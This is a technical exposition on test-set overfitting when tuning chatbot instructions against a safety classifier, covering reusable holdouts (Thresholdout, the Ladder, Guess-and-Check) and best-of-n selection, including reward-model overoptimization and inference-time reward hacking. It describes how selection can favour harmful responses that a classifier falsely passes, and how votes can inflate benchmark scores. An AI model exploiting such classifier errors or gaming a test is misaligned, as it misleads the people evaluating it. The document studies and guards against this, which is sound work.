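An analyst could submit all of the random classifiers in one batch because only the final vote depends on their scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to overfit the test set. Ullman points out in *Preventing Overfitting in Adaptive Data Analysis* that the usual corrections for multiple comparisons do not prevent this. For a fixed list of 1,001 classifiers, the union bound allows an error of 7.3 points, but the vote's test score is off by 21 points.

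To copy this exactly, a chatbot team would need versions that make a separate arbitrary choice on every prompt, and nobody writes instructions that do this. Suppose the chatbot can answer in two styles, the classifier passes exactly one of them on each prompt, and nothing about the prompt predicts which. Each version picks a style using a hash of the prompt's text. A vote among the better-scoring versions would then raise the measured pass rate without raising the pass rate on new prompts.

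A milder form is ordinary practice, though. A team tests 100 small edits one at a time, keeps each one that raised the pass rate, and combines them in one set of instructions. Dwork and colleagues' first paper analyzes a similar case. An analyst has n data points with 100 attributes, all pure noise, checks whether each attribute's sample average is positive or negative, and combines the 100 signs into one linear model. The true value of the model's objective is zero, but its expected value on the sample is √(2/π) × √(100/n), or about a quarter of a standard deviation for 1,000 data points. Inflation from edits to instructions accumulates this way only if each edit's chance effect on particular test prompts persists when the other edits are present. Edits to wording interact, so some of that effect is probably lost.

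Statisticians knew of a similar problem long before machine learning contests. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes Freedman's paradox, in which an analyst picks the variables that look related to an outcome and then fits a model to them on the same data. Standard tests then show significant relationships where there are none.

### Why the vote is a worst case

The contest entrant knows nothing about the subject and the submissions have no merit, so any gain is noise. Developers usually edit instructions for reasons that also apply to new prompts, and in those cases part of any rise in the pass rate is real. One set of instructions also governs all the prompts, so developers can't easily adjust the outcome on each prompt separately.

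The number of possible answers matters as well. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, wanted to explain why ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, had survived years of reuse. With two classes, learning that a guess is wrong reveals the right label. With 1,000 classes it reveals almost nothing. For c equally likely classes, they prove that no procedure can push the measured accuracy above chance by more than an amount of order

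max(√(k/(cn)), k/n),

apart from logarithmic factors. While k is below about n/c, the first term is the larger, and reaching a given inflation takes a number of queries proportional to c. Above that point the second term takes over. It corresponds to a procedure that works out the exact labels of some test items and guesses the rest.

Acharya and Suresh (2019), in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, found efficient procedures that reach this limit, so it cannot be improved by more than logarithmic factors. The simplest uses a single query that labels every item as class 1, then switches every item to class 2 if the score is below chance. Even this procedure creates a small bias. Their procedures for larger k also use the scores only to choose the final answer.

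Feldman and colleagues also attacked ImageNet, which has 50,000 test images and 1,000 classes, starting from the predictions of a model that was about 75% accurate. Their best attack chose between the model's most likely classes for each image and overfitted by about 3 percentage points after 5,000 queries. They advise treating n as the number of items whose answer is still uncertain, and the number of classes as the number of roughly equally likely answers for those items.

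On a safety test, the advice about n makes the problem look smaller. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 prompts pass under every version and the other 100 depend on an arbitrary choice between two styles. A vote among 100 random versions then raises the measured pass rate from 95% to about 97%, a rise of about 2 points compared with 7 in the table. The advice about classes is less reassuring, because the classifier either passes or blocks a response, and on most prompts many different responses would pass. A benchmark that tests a guard model against "safe" and "unsafe" labels has only two classes, which makes it the easiest kind to overfit. The length of time ImageNet has remained useful is therefore weak evidence that a safety test set will last as long.

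### Limits on any method of answering

Dwork and colleagues showed that an efficient method can handle about n² adaptive queries if it adds random noise to its answers instead of returning plain averages. They also showed that a very slow method can handle a number nearly exponential in n. Their results left open whether an efficient method could handle far more than n² queries. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026) examines whether methods like theirs need randomness at all.

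*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no efficient method stays accurate on more than about n³ adaptive queries. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to about n², which matches what the noisy method achieves. Both results assume, as cryptographers routinely do, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

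The proofs describe an analyst who tries to make the answers fail. The analyst knows the population but not which n data points the answering method holds. The queries come from fingerprinting codes, a tool for tracing pirated copies of a film back to the people who leaked them. If the method answers these queries accurately, the analyst can gradually work out its data points from the answers. In Hardt and Ullman's version, the analyst identifies one point per round, using about n² queries each time, and encryption stops the method from learning anything extra from the queries. Once the analyst has identified nearly all the points, the analyst can easily find a query on which those points do not represent the population. Steinke and Ullman's version uses a code that traces all the points in one continuous exchange, so it needs only about n² queries in total.

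The results also require data with too many dimensions for the sample to cover most of the possibilities, a condition text easily meets. With about n² dimensions, even unlimited computing power does not help.

With 1,000 test prompts, n² is a million queries. A team that tests a few hundred versions by hand will not get near that, and does not know the population of prompts in the way the proofs assume, so the hardness results do not rule out protection for such a team. However, the n² figure is for a fixed, coarse level of accuracy. In Dwork and colleagues' original guarantee for the noisy method, the number of prompts needed also grows as 1/ε^2.5, a factor of about 18,000 for an error of 2 points.

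### What a team tuning system prompts can assume

All of these bounds assume that the test prompts are independent random draws from the prompts the system will receive in use. Teams often violate this assumption before they start tuning, by writing the prompts themselves or taking them from a public benchmark. The bounds then apply only to the population the test prompts represent, if there is one. Near-copies among the prompts also reduce the effective n. Suppose 1,000 prompts come from 100 templates with ten variants each, and a version always passes or fails all ten together. The team effectively has 100 data points, so the limit for 100 fixed versions is 20 percentage points instead of 6.4.

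The fixed-list bound holds for a planned sweep, in which the team writes every version before running any. It fails once the team uses the results to write another version and scores that on the same prompts. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) handles the cases in between by counting rounds, where a round is a batch of queries that do not depend on one another's answers. Two sweeps, the second planned after the first, make two rounds. A low count doesn't make plain averages safe, since the majority vote needs only two rounds, but it does make it practical to set aside a separate set of prompts for each round.

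Tuning only the classifier's threshold is much safer. If the team keeps one response per prompt, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error at all possible thresholds at once. With 1,000 prompts, there is a 95% probability that every threshold's measured pass rate is within 4.3 points of its true rate. That is the same limit as for a single version, and it holds however often the team looks at the results. A rise in the measured pass rate from a looser threshold therefore mostly reflects a real rise in Q, though the extra passes may be false ones.

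In the contest, the entrant sees only a score. A team that edits instructions usually also reads the blocked responses, and 50 transcripts contain far more information than 50 pass rates. Reading them is how developers find real faults, but it also lets them write a rule that fixes one test prompt and nothing else. Description length gives no useful limit on overfitting here, because the team has learned too many bits from the transcripts.

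Another approach is to cover every set of instructions anyone could write, so how the team chose one no longer matters. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) does this for prompts that turn a model into a classifier. Prompts are strings of tokens, the word pieces that language models process, so the number of prompts of a given length is finite. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 1,000 test prompts, the union bound over all 20-token instructions gives a limit of 33 points. The paper tightens such bounds by giving more weight to prompts to which a language model assigns higher probability. If the model gives each token a probability of about 5%, the simplest bound of this type falls to 18 points.

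System prompts are usually much longer. At 200 tokens, the unweighted limit exceeds 100 points and the weighted one is still 55. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) finds the same difficulty with small samples. It proposes more informative weights, which a team can base on separate data. The bounds also assume that only the instructions change. If the team swaps the underlying model in response to the scores, it has to count those choices too.

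Automated search makes k larger and may follow the scores more closely than a person would. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) observes that tuning is effective because results are sensitive to settings, and that this sensitivity also creates room for overfitting. Theory alone cannot determine where a team with 100 versions and 1,000 prompts will end up between the 1.7 points of the winner-selection example and the 59 points of the fully adaptive bound, so the team has to check with fresh prompts.

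## Protecting a reused test set with noise and limited feedback

Fresh prompts for every new version are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to reuse one test set safely. Their methods put a program between the developers and the test prompts. The developers submit a version of the chatbot's instructions, and the program returns either a pass rate with a little noise added or no new number. If this feedback reveals little about the individual test prompts, the developers can't fit their next version to those prompts.

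### Differential privacy

The formal idea of "revealing little" comes from research on protecting personal data. Take two test sets X and X′ that differ in a single prompt. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outputs,

Pr[M(X) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ O] + δ.

When ε and δ are small, replacing any one prompt barely changes the probability of any result.

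An exact pass rate does not meet this condition. If 900 of 1,000 prompts pass, replacing one passing prompt with a failing one reduces the probability of a 90.0% reply from 1 to 0. Adding Laplace noise (a symmetric random error, most often close to zero) to the pass rate solves this. One prompt can move the pass rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, so noise with a scale of 1 point gives ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. Replacing a prompt then changes the probability of any reply by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11.

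The guarantee also holds for anything the team computes from the replies, including its next version of the instructions. Dwork and colleagues explain that it extends to a sequence of queries that each depend on earlier replies. At worst, the queries' ε values add up, but when there are many queries with small ε values, the total grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of queries.

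### From the test prompts to all prompts

Smith and Ullman sketch a short proof that a private procedure cannot overfit by much. Suppose such a procedure uses the test set to choose a version of the instructions. Pick one test prompt at random. On average, the chance that the chosen version passes on it is the measured pass rate, P. Now replace that prompt in the test set with a fresh one and run the procedure again. The original prompt had no influence on this new choice, so the chance of passing on it is, on average, the pass rate in use, Q. The two test sets differ in only one prompt, so differential privacy gives

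E[P] ≤ e^ε E[Q] + δ,

where E means the expected value. With ε = 0.02 and a negligible δ, the measured pass rate overstates the true one by at most about 2 points on average.

A *transfer theorem* extends this to a series of replies. Suppose a procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private and, with probability at least 1 − β, all its replies are within α of the pass rates on the test set. In Smith and Ullman's version of the theorem, all the replies are then within about α + ε + β + δ of the true pass rates, with probability about 1 − β − δ. More noise lowers ε but raises α, so an intermediate amount works best.

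For k queries on n prompts with noise of standard deviation σ, the largest error is of order

√k/(nσ) + σ.

The first term comes from overfitting and the second from the noise. They balance when σ is about k^(1/4)/√n, which makes the error of order k^(1/4)/√n, compared with √(k/n) for exact scores. At a fixed accuracy, the number of queries can therefore grow in proportion to n² with noise but only in proportion to n without it. To go from 100 queries to 10,000, a team needs about 10 times as many prompts with noise and 100 times as many without. In Smith and Ullman's weighted vote among random classifiers, a suitable amount of noise cuts the overstatement from about 10 points to about 6.

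### Thresholdout

Noise on every reply is wasteful if most versions have not overfitted. Thresholdout, an algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, uses up its protection only on versions whose results fail to hold up on new prompts. The team needs a set of development prompts, which it can study freely, and a holdout that only the program can read. It also chooses a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B. For each version, the program takes these steps:

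1. If the budget is zero, stop answering.
2. Compute the pass rate on the development prompts and on the holdout.
3. Add random noise to T.
4. If the two pass rates differ by no more than this noisy threshold, reply with the development rate.
5. Otherwise, reply with the holdout rate plus a little noise, and reduce the budget by one.

The noise in step 3 has two parts. One has scale 4σ and is new for every query, and the other has scale 2σ and changes only after a correction. The noise in step 5 has scale σ.

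Here is an invented run with T = 4 points, σ = 0.25 points, a budget of 2 and a holdout of 1,000 prompts. The developers never see the holdout rates or the noisy thresholds.

| Version | Development pass rate | Holdout pass rate | Gap | Noisy threshold | Reply | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.0% | 90.4% | 0.6 | 4.7 | 91.0% | 2 |
| 2 | 94.0% | 91.8% | 2.2 | 3.5 | 94.0% | 2 |
| 3 | 97.5% | 92.0% | 5.5 | 4.4 | 92.3% | 1 |
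| 4 | 95.0% | 92.6% | 2.4 | 3.1 | 95.0% | 1 |
| 5 | 98.5% | 92.9% | 5.6 | 4.9 | 92.7% | 0 |
| 6 | 97.0% | 93.0% | – | – | none | 0 |

For version 3, the team had added rules that fixed particular development prompts, and the reply shows that most of the gain was not real. But the replies are accurate only to within about T. Going by them, the team would rank version 2 above version 3, by 94.0% to 92.3%, although version 3 did slightly better on the holdout. After version 5, the team needs a new holdout.

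Dwork and colleagues also mention a one-sided form that corrects a result only when the development set makes a version look too good. It suits this case because a team does not need to use its budget on versions that do better on the holdout than on the development set.

The run above has little formal protection. Thresholdout's ε is at most 2B/(σn), which is 1.6 here. To guarantee that the holdout rates stay within 5 points of the true rates, the proof requires an ε of about 0.05, and so about 32,000 holdout prompts. The number of queries can then be exponential in n, as long as the number of corrections stays below about n².

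Dwork and colleagues tested the algorithm on synthetic data. They generated 10,000 training points and 10,000 holdout points, each with 10,000 noise attributes and a random label. An analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign. The analyst then chose those with the strongest training correlations and combined them in a simple vote. With 500 attributes, the vote scored over 63% on both sets, averaged over 100 runs, although its true accuracy was 50%.

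When the analyst accessed the holdout only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was a valid estimate to within the threshold of 4 points. For a noise attribute, the correlations in the training and holdout sets typically differ by only about 0.014, so Thresholdout usually returned the training value and the analyst learned almost nothing about the holdout. In another experiment, the researchers gave 20 attributes a weak real link to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier, so the protection had not hidden the real pattern. These results support the method but not its formal guarantee, because the researchers used settings weaker than their proof requires.

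### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for contest leaderboards, where the organiser needs an accurate score only for the best entry so far. Their algorithm works without random noise. In terms of pass rates, the team picks a margin η, and the program follows these steps for each version:

1. Compute the pass rate on the holdout.
2. If it beats the last reported best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and report it as the new best.
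3. Otherwise, repeat the old best.

With a margin of 1 point, the five versions that got replies in the Thresholdout example would get replies of 90%, 92%, 92%, 92% and 92%. Version 3 scores 92.0% on the holdout and version 5 92.9%, but neither beats 92% by more than a point. The team learns that its last three edits made no clear difference, but not how well each of those versions scores.

The reported best can rise at most about 1/η times, which limits the possible sequences of replies enough for a union bound to cover every version they might lead to. With the best choice of η, the error for k versions and n prompts is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows very slowly with k. For 100 versions and 1,000 prompts, the explicit bound is about 33 points, compared with 59 points for exact scores. If a team already knows that its first version passes 90% of the time, it can start the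 Ladder at 90% with steps of 1 point. The reported best can then rise at most ten times, and the same argument bounds the error at about 15 points.

A fixed margin is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a variant that calculates the margin from the data. It requires an improvement of at least s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the prompt-by-prompt differences between the new version and the current best. If the two versions get different verdicts on 40 of 1,000 prompts, the margin is about 0.6 percentage points. They describe this test as mainly a heuristic, because the usual significance level does not hold when earlier scores have influenced the new version.

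They attacked this version with a vote among random classifiers that had each set a new record. The resulting bias was no larger than one would expect from picking the best of many random entries. They also replayed 1,785 entries from a photo-rating contest on the website Kaggle, and only a few neighbouring places in the top ten changed. That contest had already shown little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm, but not that it was needed.

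The Ladder protects a single score, but safety tests often report a pass rate for each hazard category. A version can be the best on self-harm, or on some weighted average of categories, without being the best overall. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that reporting scores by category can remove most of the protection. For a fixed number of categories, the test set has to grow only in proportion to log k. But if users can weight the categories as they like, and the number of categories is at least a constant times log k, the test set has to grow in proportion to √k, the same rate as for answering every query.

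Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with between five and ten categories. They built thousands of random rules for sending each prompt to one of two models, then took a majority vote among the rules that had produced useful feedback. When the program revealed only new overall records, the final rule ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 48.5% of trials, averaged over the four benchmarks. When the program revealed category scores for every rule that no earlier entry had beaten in every category, the share rose to 95.2%. The attack used 2,048 rules on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, far more than a team editing instructions by hand would try. The paper does not establish how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

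### Guess-and-Check

Thresholdout can only propose the development rate as its answer. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, allow the proposal to come from any method, and require it to include a margin of error. Their algorithm, Guess-and-Check, splits the data at random into a guess set and a holdout. It handles each query as follows:

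1. Use the guess set to propose a pass rate and a margin τ.
2. Compute the holdout pass rate and its own margin, τ_h.
3. If the two rates differ by at most τ − τ_h, reply with the guess.
4. Otherwise, reply with the holdout rate, rounded as coarsely as the margin τ allows, and record a correction.
5. If no rounding would keep the margin valid, stop.

The budget is the total probability of a wrong reply, say 5%, and each query uses part of it. A confirmed guess uses little. After a correction, the program has to widen the margins for later queries, because it must allow for every query at which the correction could have occurred and every value it could have returned.

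Suppose a holdout has 1,000 prompts and each guess has a margin of 10 points. With the simplest formula for τ_h, the holdout's own margin is 4.8 points on the first query. By the twentieth query, it is 7.3 points if the program has confirmed every guess, and 9.6 points if it had to correct the tenth. In the second case, the program will also correct the next guess unless it is within 0.4 points of the holdout rate.

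Pass rates near 0% or 100% vary less than those near 50%, and Rogers and colleagues give a tighter formula that uses this. In a test where the true averages were 0.9, the formula let the algorithm answer almost 100 times as many queries on the larger datasets.

The experiments used synthetic queries. With at least 2,000 data points, Guess-and-Check answered more queries than the simple method of giving each query its own share of the data. In one run with 30,000 data points and 40,000 queries, it needed only four corrections, and its stated margins were almost always within a factor of two of the largest actual error. But the margin in that run started at 6 percentage points and grew to 17 after the corrections. Only about 200 of the 40,000 queries were designed to exploit earlier answers, so a team that adapts every version to the last reply might use up the budget much faster.

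### Costs in practice

The proven guarantees need very large test sets. For Thresholdout to answer 100 queries to within 5 points, with 95% probability and a budget of ten corrections, the main theorem of Dwork and colleagues requires about 55 million holdout prompts. Using a new test set for every version would give the same accuracy with about 1,660 prompts per version, or 166,000 in all. By these formulas, using new test sets takes fewer prompts in total for up to about 32,000 versions. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the theorem's settings for direct use. However, Rogers and colleagues found that even the best guarantees for noisy answers beat simple splitting only when both the dataset and the number of rounds are large.

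The algorithms perform much better in experiments than the proofs guarantee. In Rogers and colleagues' tests, Thresholdout answered all 40,000 queries to within 10 percentage points whenever the dataset had more than 5,000 examples, although no known bound gave a useful guarantee at that size. A team could reasonably use Thresholdout with mild settings as a safeguard, but could not then cite the theorem as proof that its pass rate is accurate.

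Keeping the holdout secret also limits how developers can find faults. No amount of noise on the scores protects the holdout if developers read the blocked responses to its prompts, so they have to read responses to their development prompts instead.

Very limited feedback may still be enough to make progress. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had research agents based on the language model Claude Opus build machine-learning models for eight tasks. The agents learned only whether each new model beat the best so far. On held-out data for all eight tasks, their final models matched or slightly outperformed those of agents that saw full scores.

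The guarantees in this experiment were also tight enough to be useful. The researchers allowed at most 50 submissions and seven improvements per run. On the five classification tasks, none of which was a safety test, the 95% margins ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the observed gaps between validation and held-out scores were 0 to 1.9 points. The validation sets had 5,000 to 50,000 items; with 1,000, the simplest form of the researchers' bound would give a margin of about 10 points at the seventh improvement. The agents that saw full scores did not overfit noticeably either, so the benefit was a guarantee rather than a visible reduction in overfitting.

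### False passes with an unlimited test set

All these methods protect the answer to whatever query the team asks. If the query is whether the classifier passed the response, they protect the measured pass rate but don't correct the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the development set and the holdout are both unlimited, so that P equals Q exactly and test-set overfitting is impossible. The team compares two versions of its chatbot, and version B gives dangerous medical advice in the calm clinical tone that the classifier tends to pass.

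| Per 1,000 responses | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, passed | 930 | 890 |
| Harmless, blocked (false block) | 20 | 10 |
| Harmful, blocked | 45 | 10 |
| Harmful, passed (false pass) | 5 | 90 |
| Pass rate of responses | 93.5% | 98.0% |
| Harm among passed responses | 0.5% | 9.2% |

Thresholdout finds no gap between the development rate and the holdout rate, so it returns 98.0% for version B and uses none of its budget. The Ladder, with a margin of 1 point, reports version B as a new best. Guess-and-Check confirms a guess of 98.0%. All three results are correct, but a team that relies on them will choose the version with 18 times as many false passes.

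More noise would not help, because it would make the reported 98.0% vary more without changing its average. Perfect privacy would not help either. A team could choose version B using only its development prompts and the same classifier, without querying the holdout. Its choice would then have ε = 0 with respect to the holdout, but 90 of every 1,000 responses would still be harmful and pass.

To protect a measure of harm, the team needs a different query, such as whether a response is both harmful and passed. The true rates are 0.5% for version A and 9.0% for version B, and the same algorithms can estimate them from a finite holdout with trusted labels. This works well for tuning a guard model, because the labelled texts stay the same while the guard model changes. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, for example, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) run Guess-and-Check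 on labelled attacks, so their guarantee covers the share of attacks that the guardrail misses.

When a team tunes the chatbot itself, every new version writes new responses, so the old labels soon stop applying. Someone has to label the new responses before the program can answer the query. With 100 versions and 1,000 holdout prompts, that means labelling up to 100,000 responses.

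## Experiments on picking the highest-scoring response

Protecting the test set does not fix the classifier's mistakes, and best-of-n makes those mistakes more likely to reach the user. A response can have the highest score of n because it is good or because the classifier scores it too high. In auctions, economists call this effect the *winner's curse*. When many bidders estimate the value of the same item, the highest bid usually comes from someone who overestimated it.

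Suppose the true quality of a chatbot's responses follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer adds an independent error of the same size. On average, the top-scoring of 4 responses then has a score 1.5 above the mean, but its true quality is only 0.7 above the mean. With 64 responses, the figures are 3.3 and 1.7. Half of the apparent gain is error, but true quality still rises as more responses are sampled. With real scorers, true quality can instead fall as the number of responses grows.

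### Measuring the strength of selection

Researchers usually measure how hard a method selects by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the responses it returns and the responses the chatbot would give unaided. This is the average, over returned responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely selection made each one. Let u be a response's percentile by score, from 0 to 1. Best-of-n makes that response nuⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, and the average of ln u over returned responses is −1/n, so

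KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 0.64 for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64 and 4.55 for n = 256. It assumes that no two responses tie. A classifier that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" produces many ties, which weakens selection.

A retry loop with no limit on tries has a KL divergence of −ln s, where s is the probability that a draw passes. In the earlier example with easy and hard prompts, that is 0.04 for an easy prompt and 2.3 for a hard one, about the same as best-of-27. The comparison is rough because methods with the same KL divergence can have different effects. Reinforcement learning, for instance, uses a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar change in quality.

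Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that KL divergence also limits how much selection can improve quality. If true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, selection can raise its average by at most σ√(2KL). For n = 64 the limit is 2.5 standard deviations, and a perfect scorer would raise the average by 2.3. The same inequality limits how far selection can inflate the scorer's error. The researchers trace the square root to work by Russo and Zou on selection bias in adaptive data analysis, the field that also produced the reusable test sets.

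### True reward that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the experiment that much later work copies. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on preference labels from the large model for up to 90,000 pairs of responses. They then drew responses from a GPT-3 model, picked the one that a small reward model scored highest, and scored it with the large one.

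As n grew, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. With d = √KL, the large model's score followed the curve

true reward = d(α − βd),

measured from the average response. Here α is the gain from mild selection and β sets how fast the damage grows. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted a run up to n = 60,000.

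True reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at n = 64, for example, the curve would give these values:

| Draws | KL divergence | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 69% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 100% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 87% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 40% |
| 890,000 | 12.7 | 0% |

The decline is slow because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of responses sampled. A slow decline is less reassuring for safety than for quality, because a rare but severe harm barely changes an average.

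The true reward peaked higher with larger scorers, and α and β changed smoothly with scorer size. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, scorers of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the true reward and reduced its decline. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

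Independent bell-curve errors cannot explain the fall, as the opening example shows. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the scorer's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a scorer can learn to reward length. Strong selection then picks answers so long that the extra length no longer helps.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with current models. They treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, used scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and tested n up to 8,192. They also varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest true reward that best-of-n reached grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), which rises by only 40% over that 500-fold range. For the smallest scorer, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M explained 99.0%,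 and M itself explained only 57%, so the exact form is uncertain but growth is much slower than linear. More training data therefore allows stronger selection, but the returns diminish quickly.

Both experiments treat another model's scores as the truth, so they can't detect mistakes that the two models share. If both overrate calm, clinical wording, the results will count that wording as a real improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models are substantially correlated, and that their design leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. The scores also mostly measure quality, and apart from the work of Wachi and colleagues on ranking responses that pass a safety filter, the best-of-n experiments described here do not test for harm. They are good evidence that a learned score can stop tracking the truth under selection, but they don't show how many draws a team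 can take before its safety classifier becomes unreliable.

### How many turning points?

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the rise and fall in true reward. The definition applies to selection methods with a strength setting θ, such as n in best-of-n, where raising θ raises both the average proxy score and the KL divergence. *Inference-time reward hacking* occurs if, beyond some value of θ, the average true reward is lower than it was at that value, even though the proxy score keeps rising. The *hacking threshold* is the value of θ at which the average true reward peaks.

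In their toy example, true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is again the percentile by proxy score. True reward peaks at the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. If the best possible response is worth 1, the response with the highest proxy score has an average true reward of 0.19 with one draw, 0.68 with 12 or 13, and 0.27 with 100.

Their main theorem states that for best-of-n and similar methods, the average true reward either always moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point. That leaves four patterns:

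- **Monotonic improvement:** stronger selection always helps.
- **Reward hacking:** true reward rises, then falls.
- **Reward grokking:** true reward falls, then rises.
- **Immediate decline:** any selection makes things worse.

The theorem claims this for every bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 0.0864u − 0.1u¹⁰ + 0.055u¹⁰⁰. Under best-of-n its average is

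0.0864n/(n + 1) − 0.1n/(n + 10) + 0.055n/(n + 100).

This value rises to 0.043 at n = 3, falls to 0.020 at about n = 50, and then rises towards 0.041. The proof fails because it applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. The slope of average true reward with respect to n is the integral of r′(u)(−ln u)uⁿ, where r′ is the slope of true reward, and this integral cannot change sign more often than r′ does. A safety classifier could break this condition, for example by giving its highest scores to plain refusals, slightly lower scores to a cluster of false passes, and lower scores still to ordinary harmless answers. A team that saw harm rising or falling with n could then not assume that the trend would continue.

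### Softer selection

A team can also select less strongly for high scores without drawing fewer responses. Soft best-of-n, which Khalaf and colleagues use as a hedge, draws n responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0, every response is equally likely to be picked, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. With λ = 5, three responses scoring 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have probabilities of 57%, 35% and 8%.

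If all scores lie between 0 and 1, each response's weight lies between 1 and e^λ. Soft best-of-n can therefore raise the probability of a harmful response by a factor of at most e^λ, however many responses it draws. With λ = 1, a prompt that normally produces a harmful response 2% of the time would do so at most 5.4% of the time. With λ = 5, the factor is 148, so the limit offers no real protection.

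Soft best-of-n has two settings to tune, n and λ. Khalaf and colleagues propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which has only one, μ. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many responses. In theory, the best trade-off between proxy score and KL divergence comes from reweighting every possible response by exp(λ × score), but nobody can compute this over all possible texts. Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is at most 0.007 higher than this ideal's at the same average proxy score. It therefore raises the proxy score efficiently, but it can still pass the hacking threshold.

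The formula for soft best-of-n is the same as that of the *exponential mechanism*, a standard tool of differential privacy. In the notation of *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity* (2019), the mechanism picks outcome y with probability proportional to

exp(εu(x, y)/(2Δu)).

Here u(x, y) is the quality score of y computed from a dataset x, and Δu is the most that one person's data can change that score. The choice is then ε-differentially private with respect to the dataset.

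This guarantee is useful when the scores come from a test set. Suppose a team chooses among 40 versions of its instructions by their pass rates on 1,000 prompts. Replacing one prompt changes a pass rate by at most 0.001, so choosing with λ = 50 gives ε = 0.1. A version whose pass rate is one percentage point higher than another's is 1.65 times as likely to be chosen, and on average the choice can overfit the test prompts only slightly.

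When soft best-of-n picks among responses to one user's prompt, it uses scores from a frozen classifier and no test set, so there is no test-set overfitting to prevent. The same algebra still limits the effect of small scoring errors. If every score is within Δ of the correct one, no response's probability changes by more than a factor of e^(2λΔ). With λ = 5 and errors of up to 0.05, that factor is 1.65. But a false pass is often a large error, and with errors of up to 0.9 the factor is about 8,100.

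### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues also provide an algorithm, HedgeTune, for choosing the setting. It takes a sample of responses with both a proxy score and a true score, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and looks for the setting at which the average true reward stops changing. For best-of-n, this means solving

∫ r(u)(1 + n ln u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

where r(u) is the true reward at percentile u and the integral runs from 0 to 1. In the counterexample above, the equation has one solution at the peak, n = 3, and another at the trough, near n = 50. Plotting the whole curve is therefore safer than accepting the first solution. The researchers also say that their guarantee does not cover soft best-of-n.

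The true scores take the most work to obtain. The paper suggests getting them once, from a stronger reward model or a language model acting as judge, but a team checking for false passes would need careful human labels. It would also need enough labels among the highest-scoring responses, because about 63% of the responses that best-of-n returns come from the top 1/n of scores. If the team labels 1,000 random responses, only about four fall in the top 1/256, and those four largely determine the estimate for n = 256. Labelling extra high-scoring responses would help more than enlarging the random sample.

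In the first experiment, an artificial case, the researchers generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and made the proxy equal to the true score except among the highest scorers, where they reversed the relationship. True reward under best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson rose and then fell, and HedgeTune found the peaks. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ improved true reward by 10% over best-of-n from about 50 draws onwards. True reward here was the chance of beating a random response by at least 10%.

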